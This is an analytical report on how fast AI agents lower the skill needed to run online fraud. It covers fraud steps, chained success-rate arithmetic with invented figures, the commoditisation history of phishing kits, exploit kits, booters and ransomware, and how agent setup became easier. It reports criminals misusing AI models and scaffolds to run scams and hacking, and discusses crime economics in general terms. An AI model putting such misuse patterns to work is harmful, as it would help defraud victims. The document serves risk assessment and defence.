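# How fast AI agents lower the skill needed to commit fraud

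## What running a fraud takes, and what the skill barrier is

Online fraud is the use of deception over the internet, the telephone network or messaging services to obtain money or personal information. Common forms include romance scams, in which the fraudster poses as a prospective partner, investment scams with fictitious trading platforms, job scams, and the impersonation of company executives or police officers. Estimates of losses are rough because many victims never report them. INTERPOL (2026) quoted an estimate of $442 billion for worldwide losses in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. A foreword to the *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of fraudsters' methods, gives $579 billion for the same year.

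Britain's national reporting agency recorded a 370% rise in 2025–26 in fraud reports that identified AI as an enabler, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026). Part of the rise may come from people having learned to look for AI. Most of the concern is now about agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and memory and so can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Safety assessments often discount the use of agents for fraud on the grounds that setting one up is too difficult for ordinary people. Judging that claim requires knowing what work a fraud involves.

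### The steps of an online fraud

Criminologists use crime scripts to break an offence into steps, from preparation to aftermath. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a study of one kind of online sexual deception for money, mentions earlier scripts for credit card fraud, the trade in stolen data and fraudulently obtained airline tickets.

Two recent breakdowns of fraud overlap considerably. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement with the victim, evasion of detection, and scaling. Bergeron and colleagues, who write mainly for banks, have seven categories. These also begin with reconnaissance and gathering resources, but they end with monetization, the conversion of stolen assets into funds the fraudster can use. Mai and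 colleagues have no separate stage for this, although a fraudster gains nothing without it.

The table below divides a typical fraud into seven steps. The right-hand column is a judgement based mostly on evidence about how scam organisations divide their work.

| Step | What it involves | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Picking out people who have money and may respond | Labour |
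| Making contact | Sending opening messages from accounts that platforms have not blocked | Access, then labour |
| Holding the conversation | Building trust or alarm, over minutes or over months | Labour |
| Providing fake sites and identities | Profiles, documents, imitation trading platforms | Technical skill, or money to buy them |
| Avoiding detection | Escaping the notice of platforms, banks and police | Technical skill and organisation |
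| Taking payment | Persuading the victim to pay, and having somewhere for the money to go | Skilled labour and access |
| Cashing out | Turning the payment into money the fraudster can keep and spend | Organisation and access |

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the division of labour. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting, a scam that uses a false relationship to draw people into fake cryptocurrency investments. The scam starts with mass outreach (the "hook"), then builds trust (the "line") and finally extracts money (the "sinker"). In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on outreach and trust-building, and the organisations trained recruits without any experience to do both from scripts.

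Operators who lack the technical skill to make fake sites and identities can buy them. One trafficked worker said a replica trading platform cost a little over $200. Operators often set up their profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, describes syndicates that increasingly act as service providers and sell fraud tools to others.

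Payment is harder to delegate. In all 145 accounts that Gressel and colleagues collected, senior specialists took over once the victim was ready to invest, since a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation. Senior staff also ran the laundering. INTERPOL reports that fraud networks increasingly work with specialised money-laundering groups, and some recruit money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of criminal forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) class cashing out, administration and customer management as "boring" logistical work. They see the difficulty of automating this work as a main barrier to growth for many criminal businesses.

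The sequence also holds for scams other than romance scams. *Anansi* (2026) traces job scams from an unsolicited message, through a friendly "HR" contact and a dashboard of fictitious earnings, to escalating deposits and a final large payment. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes the scams the company has disrupted as a ping (cold outreach), a zing (enthusiasm or panic) and a sting (extraction). How much each step matters varies a great deal, however. A false demand for a police fine may need a few minutes of conversation, a false romance needs months, and some identity theft needs no conversation.

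Only two of the seven steps mainly require technical skill, and a person can avoid one of those by buying what they need. Someone who cannot program also lacks several other things a fraud requires, and AI may supply some of these but not others.

### Agents, scaffolds and open-weight models

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text in response to a prompt. By itself, it answers and stops. Hughes and colleagues explain how it becomes an agent. Developers train the model to produce short commands in a fixed format, such as an instruction to read a file, as well as ordinary prose. Other software scans the output for these commands, runs them, and returns the results to the model as part of the next prompt. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

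The software that does this is the scaffold, which consists of the loop, the tools, the memory and the connections to other services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in nearly the same sense, and gives memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its behaviour, as an AI that makes plans, adapts over many steps and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". The two descriptions are compatible because the scaffold makes this behaviour possible.

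How much skill a fraud takes may depend more on the scaffold, the software built around the model, than on the model itself. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity. The highest-scoring operator used about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk operators, but had a scaffold that let the model chain the techniques together and carry them out. Building a scaffold takes expertise, but any number of people can copy and use one that an expert has built.

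Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's website or programming interface, so the developer can apply guardrails such as refusals, filters, and monitoring that leads to account closures. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the closure of a network of accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or cut off copies that people run on their own machines. But running one usually takes more effort than opening an account, so the least skilled people tend to depend on closed models, which are more closely supervised.

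### Assistance, partial automation and autonomy

Reports of "AI fraud" cover three quite different arrangements, and confusion between them distorts estimates of how much skill a fraudster still needs.

In AI-assisted fraud, a person runs every step and uses a model for parts of the work. Most of the fraud that AI companies have reported is of this type. Most of the scam activity that OpenAI disrupted in 2025 used AI within existing methods, typically to translate and to write messages and social media posts. The Cambodian network of 2026 went further by using AI to invent personas and create images of forged passports and legal notices, but its staff still conducted the scams.

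In partly automated fraud, software performs at least one step without a person approving each action, while people connect the steps and take over at the difficult points. The trade site DatingNews describes a fake dating agency, also Cambodian, that combined human prompts with automation. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues about attempts to automate the opening messages, and about small trials in which one worker handled several machine-written chats at once. The researchers heard of no scam in which agents did all the trust-building. The interviews ended in 2025, so they show a minimum level of automation, which may have increased since.

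In end-to-end autonomous fraud, an agent would do everything from choosing targets to cashing out, and the human would supply a goal and some money. INTERPOL states that agentic systems can plan and execute complete fraud campaigns, "from reconnaissance to ransom demands", but its summary cites no case. That description also ends before the payment and the cash-out. Automation is further along in hacking. In most of the operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI executed or orchestrated the attack, but people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose those cases as the most notable it had seen, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse.

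Autonomy is also distinct from competence. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the grade as a design decision separate from what the agent can do. A scam agent could run unsupervised for a week without deceiving anyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that most agents in use are not fully autonomous. Autonomy affects the skill barrier because a person needs some knowledge each time they must step in.

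### Measuring the skill barrier

The skill barrier is the knowledge and practice a person needs to complete a whole workflow. It is measured by the share of people at a given skill level who succeed within a set time and budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people each had a month and $500, and three of them obtained a stranger's money in a form they could spend. The success rate would be 1.5%, and a higher rate would mean a lower barrier. If 12 people succeeded in the same test with AI, the rate would be 6%. The difference is the uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it.

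The success rate depends on how much time and money people have and on what counts as success. It would be higher with a year and $50,000 than with a month and $500, and writing a convincing message is far easier than keeping the money. The rate also reflects failures that have little to do with knowledge, such as a bank freezing an account. Comparing people of different skill under the same conditions helps account for these failures, since experts also have accounts frozen, though perhaps less often.

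Three levels of operator are enough for the comparison: a specialist who can build the tools, a generalist who can assemble publicly available parts by following instructions, and an ordinary user who can only use a finished product. Mai and colleagues instead distinguish a lone criminal with limited technical skill, a lone criminal with programming or security knowledge, and an organised group with specialised roles. Their scheme suits police work, but it mixes skill with organisation. For example, a scam-compound worker who pastes replies from a script is an ordinary user inside an organisation that employs specialists.

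The evidence is mixed on whether an operator's skill still matters once AI is involved. Among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues scored, technical sophistication correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the other components of the risk score. That score measures how worrying an account's activity is, not whether an attack worked, and all of the cases concern hacking. Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums and found that AI coding tools had mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners did better with ready-made scripts.

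### The weakest step

Researchers cannot ethically let novices defraud real victims, so most evidence concerns single steps, and the results have to be combined to estimate the chance of completing a whole fraud. The usual method is to multiply the chances of success at each step. For a fraud with five steps, the chance of finishing is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅, where each *p* is the chance of getting through a step given success at the steps before it. The product cannot exceed the smallest of the five.

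The figures in the next table are invented and only show the arithmetic. They are for a novice, with finding targets and making first contact combined into one step. The chance of failing at any step includes the chance of being detected.

| Step (invented figures) | No AI | AI helps with the first three | All five become easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and contacting targets | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
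| Holding the conversation | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Providing fake sites and identities | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Taking payment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Cashing out | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Whole chain | 0.7% | 10.3% | 77.4% |

Without help, fewer than one novice in a hundred finishes all five steps. Near-perfect help with the first three raises the figure to about 10%. Even certain success on those three would raise it only to 12%, because the chance of completing the last two is 0.6 × 0.2. At that stage, a service that takes over the cash-out would help far more than a model that writes better messages.

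Even with the ceiling, 1,000 novices who try would produce about 103 successful fraudsters in the middle column, instead of seven. More people may also try once the odds improve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in its models of cyberattacks, which combine the chance of success with the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage done. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the same structure applies to fraud.

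Multiplying success rates can also mislead, usually by giving too low an answer. Suppose half of all novices can do all five steps and the other half can do none. Each step has an average success rate of 0.5, so multiplication predicts that 3% will finish, when half would. Avoiding this error requires measuring each step's success rate only among people who completed the earlier steps, and such rates are scarce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a similar gap in its estimates of how often an AI completes a full cyberattack. Multiplying the rates for each phase gave 0.084, while interpreting test evidence for the whole chain gave 0.60. The paper leaves this sevenfold difference as an open question.

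A fraudster can attempt some steps many times. If one target in 200 responds, contacting 1,000 people gives a 99% chance of at least one response. Cheap automated outreach therefore helps most with steps that can be repeated, and much less with steps where each failure loses the fraudster a bank account or raises the risk of arrest.

The claim at issue, the difficulty argument, is that ordinary users cannot set up an agent that completes a fraud, because at least one step is too hard for nearly all of them. On this argument, the risk that agents add is small and will stay small as long as the work remains too hard for them.

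Official assessments contain similar arguments. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027 and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. That forecast concerned advanced attacks on computer systems. A romance scam needs nothing so advanced, and an ordinary user running one must complete a different series of steps.

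## How earlier criminal tools became services, and how long it took

Phishing, browser attacks and ransomware were once too difficult for most criminals. Other people later turned each into a product, and some of those products needed no technical skill. The histories of these techniques give some idea of how long difficulty tends to keep most criminals from using one. They are an imperfect guide to agents, partly because most concern attacks on computers and accounts, and few involve long deceptions such as romance scams.

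### From a difficult tool to a subscription

In Hughes and colleagues' account, small numbers of skilled enthusiasts built their own hacking tools in the 1980s and early 1990s. As more people came online, beginners started using tools that others had written, often without understanding them. Markets developed both for tools that were hard to use and for help configuring and operating them. Once the tools became more standard, sellers could earn more by selling the tools and help together and running the tools for customers. The result was cybercrime-as-a-service, in which buyers get the use of criminal tools, with support, without having to operate them.

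Sellers have practical reasons to run a criminal tool as a service instead of selling copies. A seller of copies has to help each buyer install the program, and buyers can give copies away. A seller who runs the program on their own servers maintains one installation, repairs it once when defenders block it, and collects a fee every month. But running a service also involves a lot of dull work. According to *Crime is boring*, operators hand much of the maintenance to poorly paid contractors, and boredom and burnout lead some of them to withdraw their services.

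Some criminal tools are better suited to being sold as services than others. *Plug and Prey* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference with transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses buy something and when they make it themselves. Strangers can easily trade a standard item, because a disappointed buyer can go to another supplier. Software written for one operation is worth little to anyone else, so criminals tend to make it within their own group or buy it through people they trust. Commoditisation, in which a technique that needed experts becomes a standard product anyone can buy, should therefore go furthest where one version suits everybody. An AI agent might weaken this rule, since a standard product that follows plain-language instructions could adapt to each buyer's needs.

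Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground has little capacity for research and mostly adapts mature products from industry and government. If so, how soon a criminal product appears depends partly on how quickly legitimate companies make the same technology easy to use.

### The six-stage model

Whether a crime spreads depends on more than ease of use. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and describe six stages in the growth of a crime. This report adds the examples below to illustrate those stages.

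1. Preconditions are the infrastructure that makes the crime possible. Ransomware, for instance, needs a way for victims in many countries to pay a stranger.
2. Barriers to entry are what a newcomer must overcome, such as a lack of skill or of some scarce resource.
3. Routes to scale are ways of growing beyond the first experiments. An offender might automate the work, hire staff, or sell the tool to other offenders.
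4. Bottlenecks hold growth back. A fraudster may find more victims than there are bank accounts to receive their money.
5. Absent or frustrated defenders let the crime continue, for example when the police who receive the complaints have no power in the country where the offenders live.
6. Saturation sets a limit, as offenders compete for the same victims or resources.

The skill barrier is mostly in the second stage. A packaged product can remove it but leave a bottleneck in place, so that many people can start a crime but few can profit from it. Criminal businesses also lack outside investors. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and colleagues compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Criminal developers have to fund new products from earlier profits, which probably slows the packaging of anything expensive to develop.

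### Phishing

Phishing is the use of fake messages and websites to trick people into giving up passwords or payment details. In *Early Phishing*, Rekouche (2011) describes AOHell, a program he wrote as a teenager that automated the theft of passwords and credit card numbers from users of America Online, then a large internet provider. It appeared in January 1995 and was the first automated phishing tool available to the public. Many similar programs followed, and amateurs used them in a great many attacks. Almost no time passed between the skilled version of the attack and the easy one, because Rekouche gave his tool away.

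Phishing for bank and payment accounts took longer to package. Criminals were imitating the payment company e-gold by 2001. According to Virus Bulletin's *Phish it yourself* (2004), researchers at the security company Sophos found free kits online in August 2004 that contained the graphics, code and text of a fake bank site, along with software for sending the emails. Anyone who downloaded a kit still had to put the site online, find addresses to write to, and turn the stolen details into money.

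*There is No Free Phish*, by Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, describes free phishing kits as complete phishing sites in an easily deployed form. These kits did not put novices on equal terms with experts. In April 2008 one Russian group was responsible for about half of all phishing attacks, according to Naraine's *Rock Phish Gang Adds Crimeware Trojan to Arsenal* (2008). eWeek's *Going Undercover in the Slimy World of Phishing* describes kits with hidden code that sent the stolen details to the kit's author as well as to the novice using it.

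The earliest well-documented subscription service, a Russian-language site called Fake-Game, came much later. Vice reported that it had been running since at least July 2015. Its users chose which company's login page to imitate, and the site handled everything else. Basic use was free. The Russian security company Dr.Web put the price of a "VIP" account at 230 roubles a month, about $3.50 at the time. The site had tutorial videos and live chat support. A report by the security company Fortinet, which Fordham University (2016) reposted, gave the site's own figures of 61,269 subscribers and 679,511 stolen logins, or about 11 logins per subscriber. The site had an obvious interest in exaggerating these figures.

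Some later services have cost more, and others have been free. Microsoft's *Cybercrime-as-a-Service, Explained* gives a price as low as $50 a month. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked more than 140,000 phishing sites in a single year to one free service with thousands of subscribers on its messaging channel. Email filters, browser warnings and two-factor authentication, which asks for a code or device as well as a password, have made each attack less productive but have not ended the trade. Subscribers still have to bring people to the fake page and find a use for the stolen accounts themselves.

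### Exploit kits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. When someone visits a page that hosts an exploit kit, the kit tests their browser for known flaws and uses one to install malicious software without their consent. In June 2004, attackers altered a number of websites so that visitors using Internet Explorer picked up a program that recorded their keystrokes. This required knowledge of the browser's flaws and the ability to break into web servers.

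Packaged kits were on sale by 2006, one of the earliest for about $20. MPack, a more capable product from late that year, cost $500 to $1,000 and came with updates and technical support. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, added subscriptions. Customers could license it for about $1,500 a year or rent it on the author's servers for shorter periods. By early 2012 it accounted for nearly 30% of the web threats that Sophos detected.

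A customer who rented a kit still had to bring visitors to the page, supply the malicious software that the kit would install, and make money from the infected computers. Other sellers offered help with each of these tasks, so a person with money could buy most of the chain, but someone still had to choose the suppliers and make the pieces work together. In the terms used here, the kits were more useful to generalists than to ordinary users.

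The trade in exploit kits later shrank. Russian police arrested Blackhole's author in October 2013, and customers soon abandoned the kit. Competitors filled the gap until the largest of them, Angler, disappeared in June 2016, shortly after another group was arrested in Russia. By then browsers had begun to update themselves automatically, and the plug-ins that supplied many of the flaws were going out of use. Kits could still be rented in 2017, one for about $80 a day, but they worked on fewer and fewer computers. Exploit kits need a steady supply of new flaws, and when these became expensive, the barrier to using the kits rose again.

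### DDoS-for-hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack disables a website or connection by overloading it with traffic from many computers at once. In August 1999, a DDoS attack from more than 200 machines disabled a computer at the University of Minnesota for over two days. The attacker first had to take control of those machines. By 2004, a Californian named Jeanson Ancheta was selling access to networks of hijacked computers, called botnets, so customers no longer had to build their own, though they still had to know how to use them.

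By about 2010, websites were selling attacks to customers who only had to pay a subscription and enter a target. These sites became known as booters, from gamers' slang for knocking an opponent offline. The largest charged from €15 a month and had 136,000 registered users when police closed it in April 2018. A British teenager made about $385,000 from his booter, according to police figures that van Wegberg and colleagues quote.

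Most operators probably earned far less. Route Fifty's *Nothing like the mafia* (2020) describes one service whose cheap trial plan attracted about 40% of its customers, most of whom were very likely looking for a thrill. A smaller group moved to more powerful and expensive plans. The service lost money for most of the time it operated.

Booters went further than any other case in removing the need for skill, probably because the crime has so few steps. The customer doesn't have to deceive anyone or launder stolen money. Van Wegberg and colleagues suggest that the customers were mainly consumers attacking other consumers. Someone who wanted to profit from an attack would have to extort a payment, which no booter subscription included.

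Defenders have made booters harder to run but have not ended the business. Payment companies refused to serve booters, a large hacking forum banned their advertisements in 2016, and search engines began warning people who searched for them. In 2018 and 2019, police in the United States and Europe arrested operators and pursued hundreds of their customers. The surviving services turned to cryptocurrency and more cautious methods.

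### Ransomware sold to affiliates

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands payment for the key. The idea dates from 1989, when a biologist, Joseph Popp, posted infected floppy disks and asked victims to send $189 to an address in Panama. His encryption was weak and the payments were easy to trace. Criminals were using ransomware over the internet by 2005. In September 2013 CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in bitcoin, which made it much easier to collect money from victims in other countries.

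An ordinary user could get ransomware by May 2015, when a free website called Tox began generating it on request and keeping 20% of any ransom. Its creator offered the site for sale within weeks. Cheap kits followed, including one for $39 in 2016 and one for about $400 in 2017. The FBI put ransomware revenue above $1 billion for 2016. Buyers of these kits still had to infect their victims, and novices probably received only a small share of that money. Across the eight markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, malware listings of every kind brought in only $57,598 between 2011 and 2017, and ransomware was the best-selling type.

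The affiliate model, which became the normal arrangement, divided the work differently. As Microsoft describes it, developers supply the software, and affiliates break into a network and deploy it. The developers then negotiate with the victim on the affiliate's behalf, and the two sides share the ransom. DarkSide, a group active in 2020 and 2021, kept between 10% and 25%, with the lower rate for the largest ransoms. It also interviewed applicants. The service was still for specialists, because the developers handled the payment and much of the conversation with the victim but left the affiliate to break into the network, which needed the most technical skill. Affiliates could later buy that access from brokers, who sell entry to networks they have already broken into.

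Lusthaus (2025) describes the ransomware groups DarkSide and REvil as highly professional networks that show how well cybercriminals can cooperate on a large scale. DarkSide's attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 drew so much attention from the US government that the group announced within days that it was closing. In February 2024, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active group. An article in Communications of the ACM cites that operation as evidence that fast, coordinated action can deprive criminals of infrastructure and money. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, although other groups kept operating.

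### The packaging lags

The packaging lag is the time between the first skilled use of a technique and the first product that lets unskilled people use it. Its length depends on what counts as such a product. With the free phishing kits of 2004, users no longer had to design a fake site, but they still had to put it online. The table gives two lags, one to the first kit or rented tool that a generalist could use and another to the first service that did the technical work for an ordinary user. The phishing row covers only bank and payment accounts because the America Online attacks had almost no lag.

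| Case | Early skilled use | First kit or rented tool | First service | Wide use | Lag to kit | Lag to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for bank and payment accounts | 2001 | 2004 | 2015 | by 2008 | 3 years | 14 years |
| Exploit kits | 2004 | 2006 | 2010 | 2011–12 | 2 years | 6 years |
| DDoS-for-hire | 1999 | 2004 | about 2010 | mid-2010s | 5 years | about 11 years |
| Ransomware | 2005 | 2015 | 2015 | 2016 | 10 years | 10 years |

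The median lag is four years to a kit and about ten and a half years to a service. Neither number is very reliable, because there are only four cases and the dates depend on what security companies happened to notice and publish. The phishing figure is probably too long, since there may have been similar services before Fake-Game. Some histories of ransomware also date the service model to 2012, starting with a program that locked the screen without encrypting anything.

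The ransomware row depends most on the choice of starting point. The lag to a service is 26 years if counted from the floppy disks of 1989, but under two years if counted from CryptoLocker, the first version that resembled what criminals later sold. The difference is largely the time before the crime's preconditions existed, above all a convenient way to be paid. Starting from CryptoLocker also reduces the medians, to two and a half years for a kit and eight and a half for a service. The starting point for exploit kits is also uncertain, because a computer worm used a browser flaw in a comparable way in 2001. Counting from that worm would add three years to both lags.

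Phishing was common long before anyone offered it by subscription, because a fairly small number of capable people could send a very large number of emails. A technique can therefore do great harm while it is still too difficult for ordinary users. Showing that ordinary users cannot do something does not establish how much a skilled minority can do with automation.

### What criminal markets did not supply

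Van Wegberg and colleagues tried to measure directly how much of a complete crime a newcomer could buy, which histories of successful products leave open. They studied eight anonymous online markets that operated between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They divided eight criminal business models, including ransomware, social engineering scams and the sale of stolen cards, into 13 components that an offender might want to buy. They then trained a classifier on 1,500 listings that they had labelled by hand and used it to sort about 44,000 listings into categories. Because only buyers could leave feedback, they used it as a minimum count of sales.

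Ten of the 13 components were on sale in some form. The researchers found no listings for the other three, either in their sample or in a keyword search of all the data. One of the three was customer support, meaning the people who deal with victims. In the telephone category, sellers offered only phone lines, not the callers scammers would want to persuade victims. These are serious gaps for fraud because conversation takes up most of the labour in a romance scam.

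Sales were also small. Components for criminal businesses earned at least $8 million over the whole period. Of the roughly $8.5 million in the study's own breakdown, about 93% came from a category called cash-out, and the other nine categories together earned about $610,000. Most of the leading cash-out products were stolen or computer-generated card details, along with guides and recruitment advice for money mules. Few of them would help a fraudster who needs somewhere to send a victim's bank transfer, so the category's large share is weak evidence that cashing out was the easiest part of a crime to buy.

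Guides and tutorials sold to individuals brought in $2.6 million, over four times the revenue of those nine categories. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that selling a guide is different from doing the work for the buyer. Much of this trade was still at the paid-help stage of the sequence that Hughes and colleagues describe.

van Wegberg and colleagues conclude that commoditisation was "spottier" than industry reports had claimed. They note that all the parts of a ransomware business seemed to be available, and that the profits should have attracted many new entrants. Yet they saw no matching surge in the trade in components, and they infer that buyers were still stuck on some critical parts. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reported a similar conclusion from van Wegberg's later doctoral thesis: aspiring cybercriminals still faced considerable barriers, partly because not everything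 was for sale.

The study's main weakness is its choice of market. Van Wegberg and colleagues chose anonymous markets because standard goods should sell well there, but they acknowledge that such sites do not suit subscriptions and affiliate programmes, the forms that phishing services and the larger ransomware groups took. The study also leaves out non-English markets. It shows that one-off purchases from strangers could not equip a complete criminal business in those years, but it is much weaker evidence about services that criminals sold through their own websites or private channels.

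### Ordering a crime from someone else

Other services sell a finished result. In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019) tested whether such services worked by hiring people who advertised that they could break into email accounts. They invented victims with Gmail accounts, websites and colleagues, and arranged with Google to monitor the accounts. Posing as customers, they approached 27 English, Russian and Chinese services about 34 of these accounts.

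Ten services never replied, nine replied but declined the job, and three were interested in payment but did no work. Only five made a real attempt, and three of those logged in to an account. A fourth obtained a password, asked for extra money to get past the second security check, and stopped replying after the researchers paid. A customer who picked one of the 27 services at random therefore had about an 11% chance of finding one that could do what it advertised.

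Even that figure overstates how well the services work, because the researchers played the victims and often cooperated by clicking links and entering codes, which real targets would do less reliably. Google looked for the three successful services' activity elsewhere and found 372 targeted accounts in seven months of 2018, or about 13 a week. Mirian and colleagues contrast this with ordinary phishing kits, which affect more than 12 million users a year.

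The customer needed no technical skill, although some services asked for the victim's name, phone number or associates. Advertised prices were mostly between $50 and $500, but the final price could be much higher. One service advertised $123 and charged $383. The same researchers tracked another service's price for breaking into a Gmail account, which rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018. They suggest that better account protection raised the cost of each attack, and that a shrinking market left fewer customers to share the fixed costs. Prices for a mature product usually fall, so the increase supports their view that this market had not matured. If better protection was a cause, defenders made a criminal service more expensive within two years.

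### The problem of finding an honest criminal

The test purchases show that criminals who buy packaged tools still need one kind of skill. Van Wegberg and colleagues write that commoditisation lets criminals replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy". This can be hard to learn when sellers are anonymous and buyers cannot complain to the police. The phishing novices whose kits secretly copied their stolen data to someone else lost part of the value of what they had bought, even though the kits worked.

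Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, point out that a criminal market has to prevent cheating or it degenerates into a place where scammers scam one another. They add that it is unclear which of the many markets matter. Markets respond with reviews and with escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues (2020), in *Go See a Specialist*, found that on anonymous markets a seller's profile predicted a product's sales better than the product's features did. Experienced criminals probably know better than newcomers which sellers to trust, so the share of ordinary users who succeed with a service may be well below the share who would succeed if they found it.

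### Techniques that never became products

The four cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of crimes that spread and rarely record techniques that skilled criminals used for years but nobody turned into a service. Averaging only the techniques that became services makes this look quicker and more certain than it is.

Including techniques that have not become services could raise the median lag. If the table also had four techniques that had each been in skilled use for 15 years without becoming a service, only four of its eight cases would have had a service after 14 years. The median lag would then be more than 14 years, up from ten and a half. These four extra techniques are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have compiled a real list.

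The components that van Wegberg and colleagues studied offer a partial substitute, because the researchers chose them based on what criminals would need, before looking at what was for sale. Ten of the 13 components (77%) had at least one seller in the markets studied, but many of the ten were niche products. Hosting, for instance, had 20 listings in six years. Criminals may also have traded the other three components in private forums. The email-hacking services are an intermediate case, with real sellers and a simple product but very few customers.

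Other features of the sample would make the lags too long to be a good guide to the present. When phishing and DDoS attacks began, there were no large criminal forums, no cryptocurrency and no established habit of buying crime by subscription. Sellers of a new product can now use all of these from the first day. Ransomware kits in 2016 were sold on markets that had grown up around drugs, and people who sell AI products to criminals can advertise in the same forums and messaging channels as other criminal sellers. Agent software also has a large legitimate market, and its developers are working to make it easier to use.

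Ransomware is probably the closest precedent for agent-run fraud, because both have several steps and end with a payment that the offender must collect and keep. Booters, by contrast, spread to ordinary users because the customer only had to name a target. Ransomware became easy to buy in 2015, but in the following years the groups that made the most money still recruited people who could break into networks.

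## How setting up an agent became easier

Hughes and colleagues argue that criminals mostly adapt mature legitimate products. If so, the history of ordinary agent software is a rough guide to when packaged criminal versions become possible. In 2023, a person who wanted an agent had to install several programmers' tools, and the result usually did not work. By late 2026, they could subscribe to an agent or install one with a guided set-up program.

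### The first loops

Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. The model split a goal into tasks, used tools such as web search to carry one out, and used the result to choose the next. Auto-GPT's April 2023 instructions had five steps, one of which was to follow a separate set of installation instructions. Users had to install the programming language Python and other developer tools. They also needed a paid account for OpenAI's programming interface, which a ChatGPT subscription did not include. *AutoGPT First Try and Tutorial* (2023) shows that they then had to copy a secret key into a hidden settings file and start the program from a terminal, a window for typed commands.

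New Atlas' *The insane promise* describes how a writer who had last programmed in the 1980s managed all this by pasting error messages into ChatGPT and following its explanations. We can't infer a success rate from one journalist's experience, but AI could evidently already guide a persistent novice through the installation.

Light use was cheap. One run made 94 requests to the model for about 45 cents, although a 50-step plan with very long inputs could have cost $14.40. The results were poor, and the writer had yet to see an agent finish a job and stop. One told to design a birthday card produced some text and three bullet points, and others got stuck repeating web searches.

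Several websites already offered similar agents that needed no installation. The packaging lag was therefore about a month, measured to the first product that was easy to set up. But that product was of little use because its model kept losing track of its task, which easier installation could not fix.

### Frameworks, connectors and coding agents

Developer frameworks such as LangGraph supplied ready-made code for the loop, memory and tool use. Users still had to write the code that joined these pieces, so frameworks mainly saved time for people who could already build an agent. Low-code tools replace most of the programming with forms and diagrams. In a small pilot in *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026), technical users took about 40 minutes on average to adapt a chat agent for a gym, and non-technical users took about 43. The researchers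 had built the agent beforehand, so these times exclude most of the setup work.

Connecting an agent to email, calendars or databases used to require separate code for each service. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. A year later ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, and there were 10,000 active MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to particular services (Soria Parra, 2025, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*). Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the public registry in August 2026.

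Someone still had to configure the connections. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications and found that 85.2% set up their connections through settings files, which follow no common naming convention. Generalists can follow a guide to editing such a file, but many ordinary users have never opened one.

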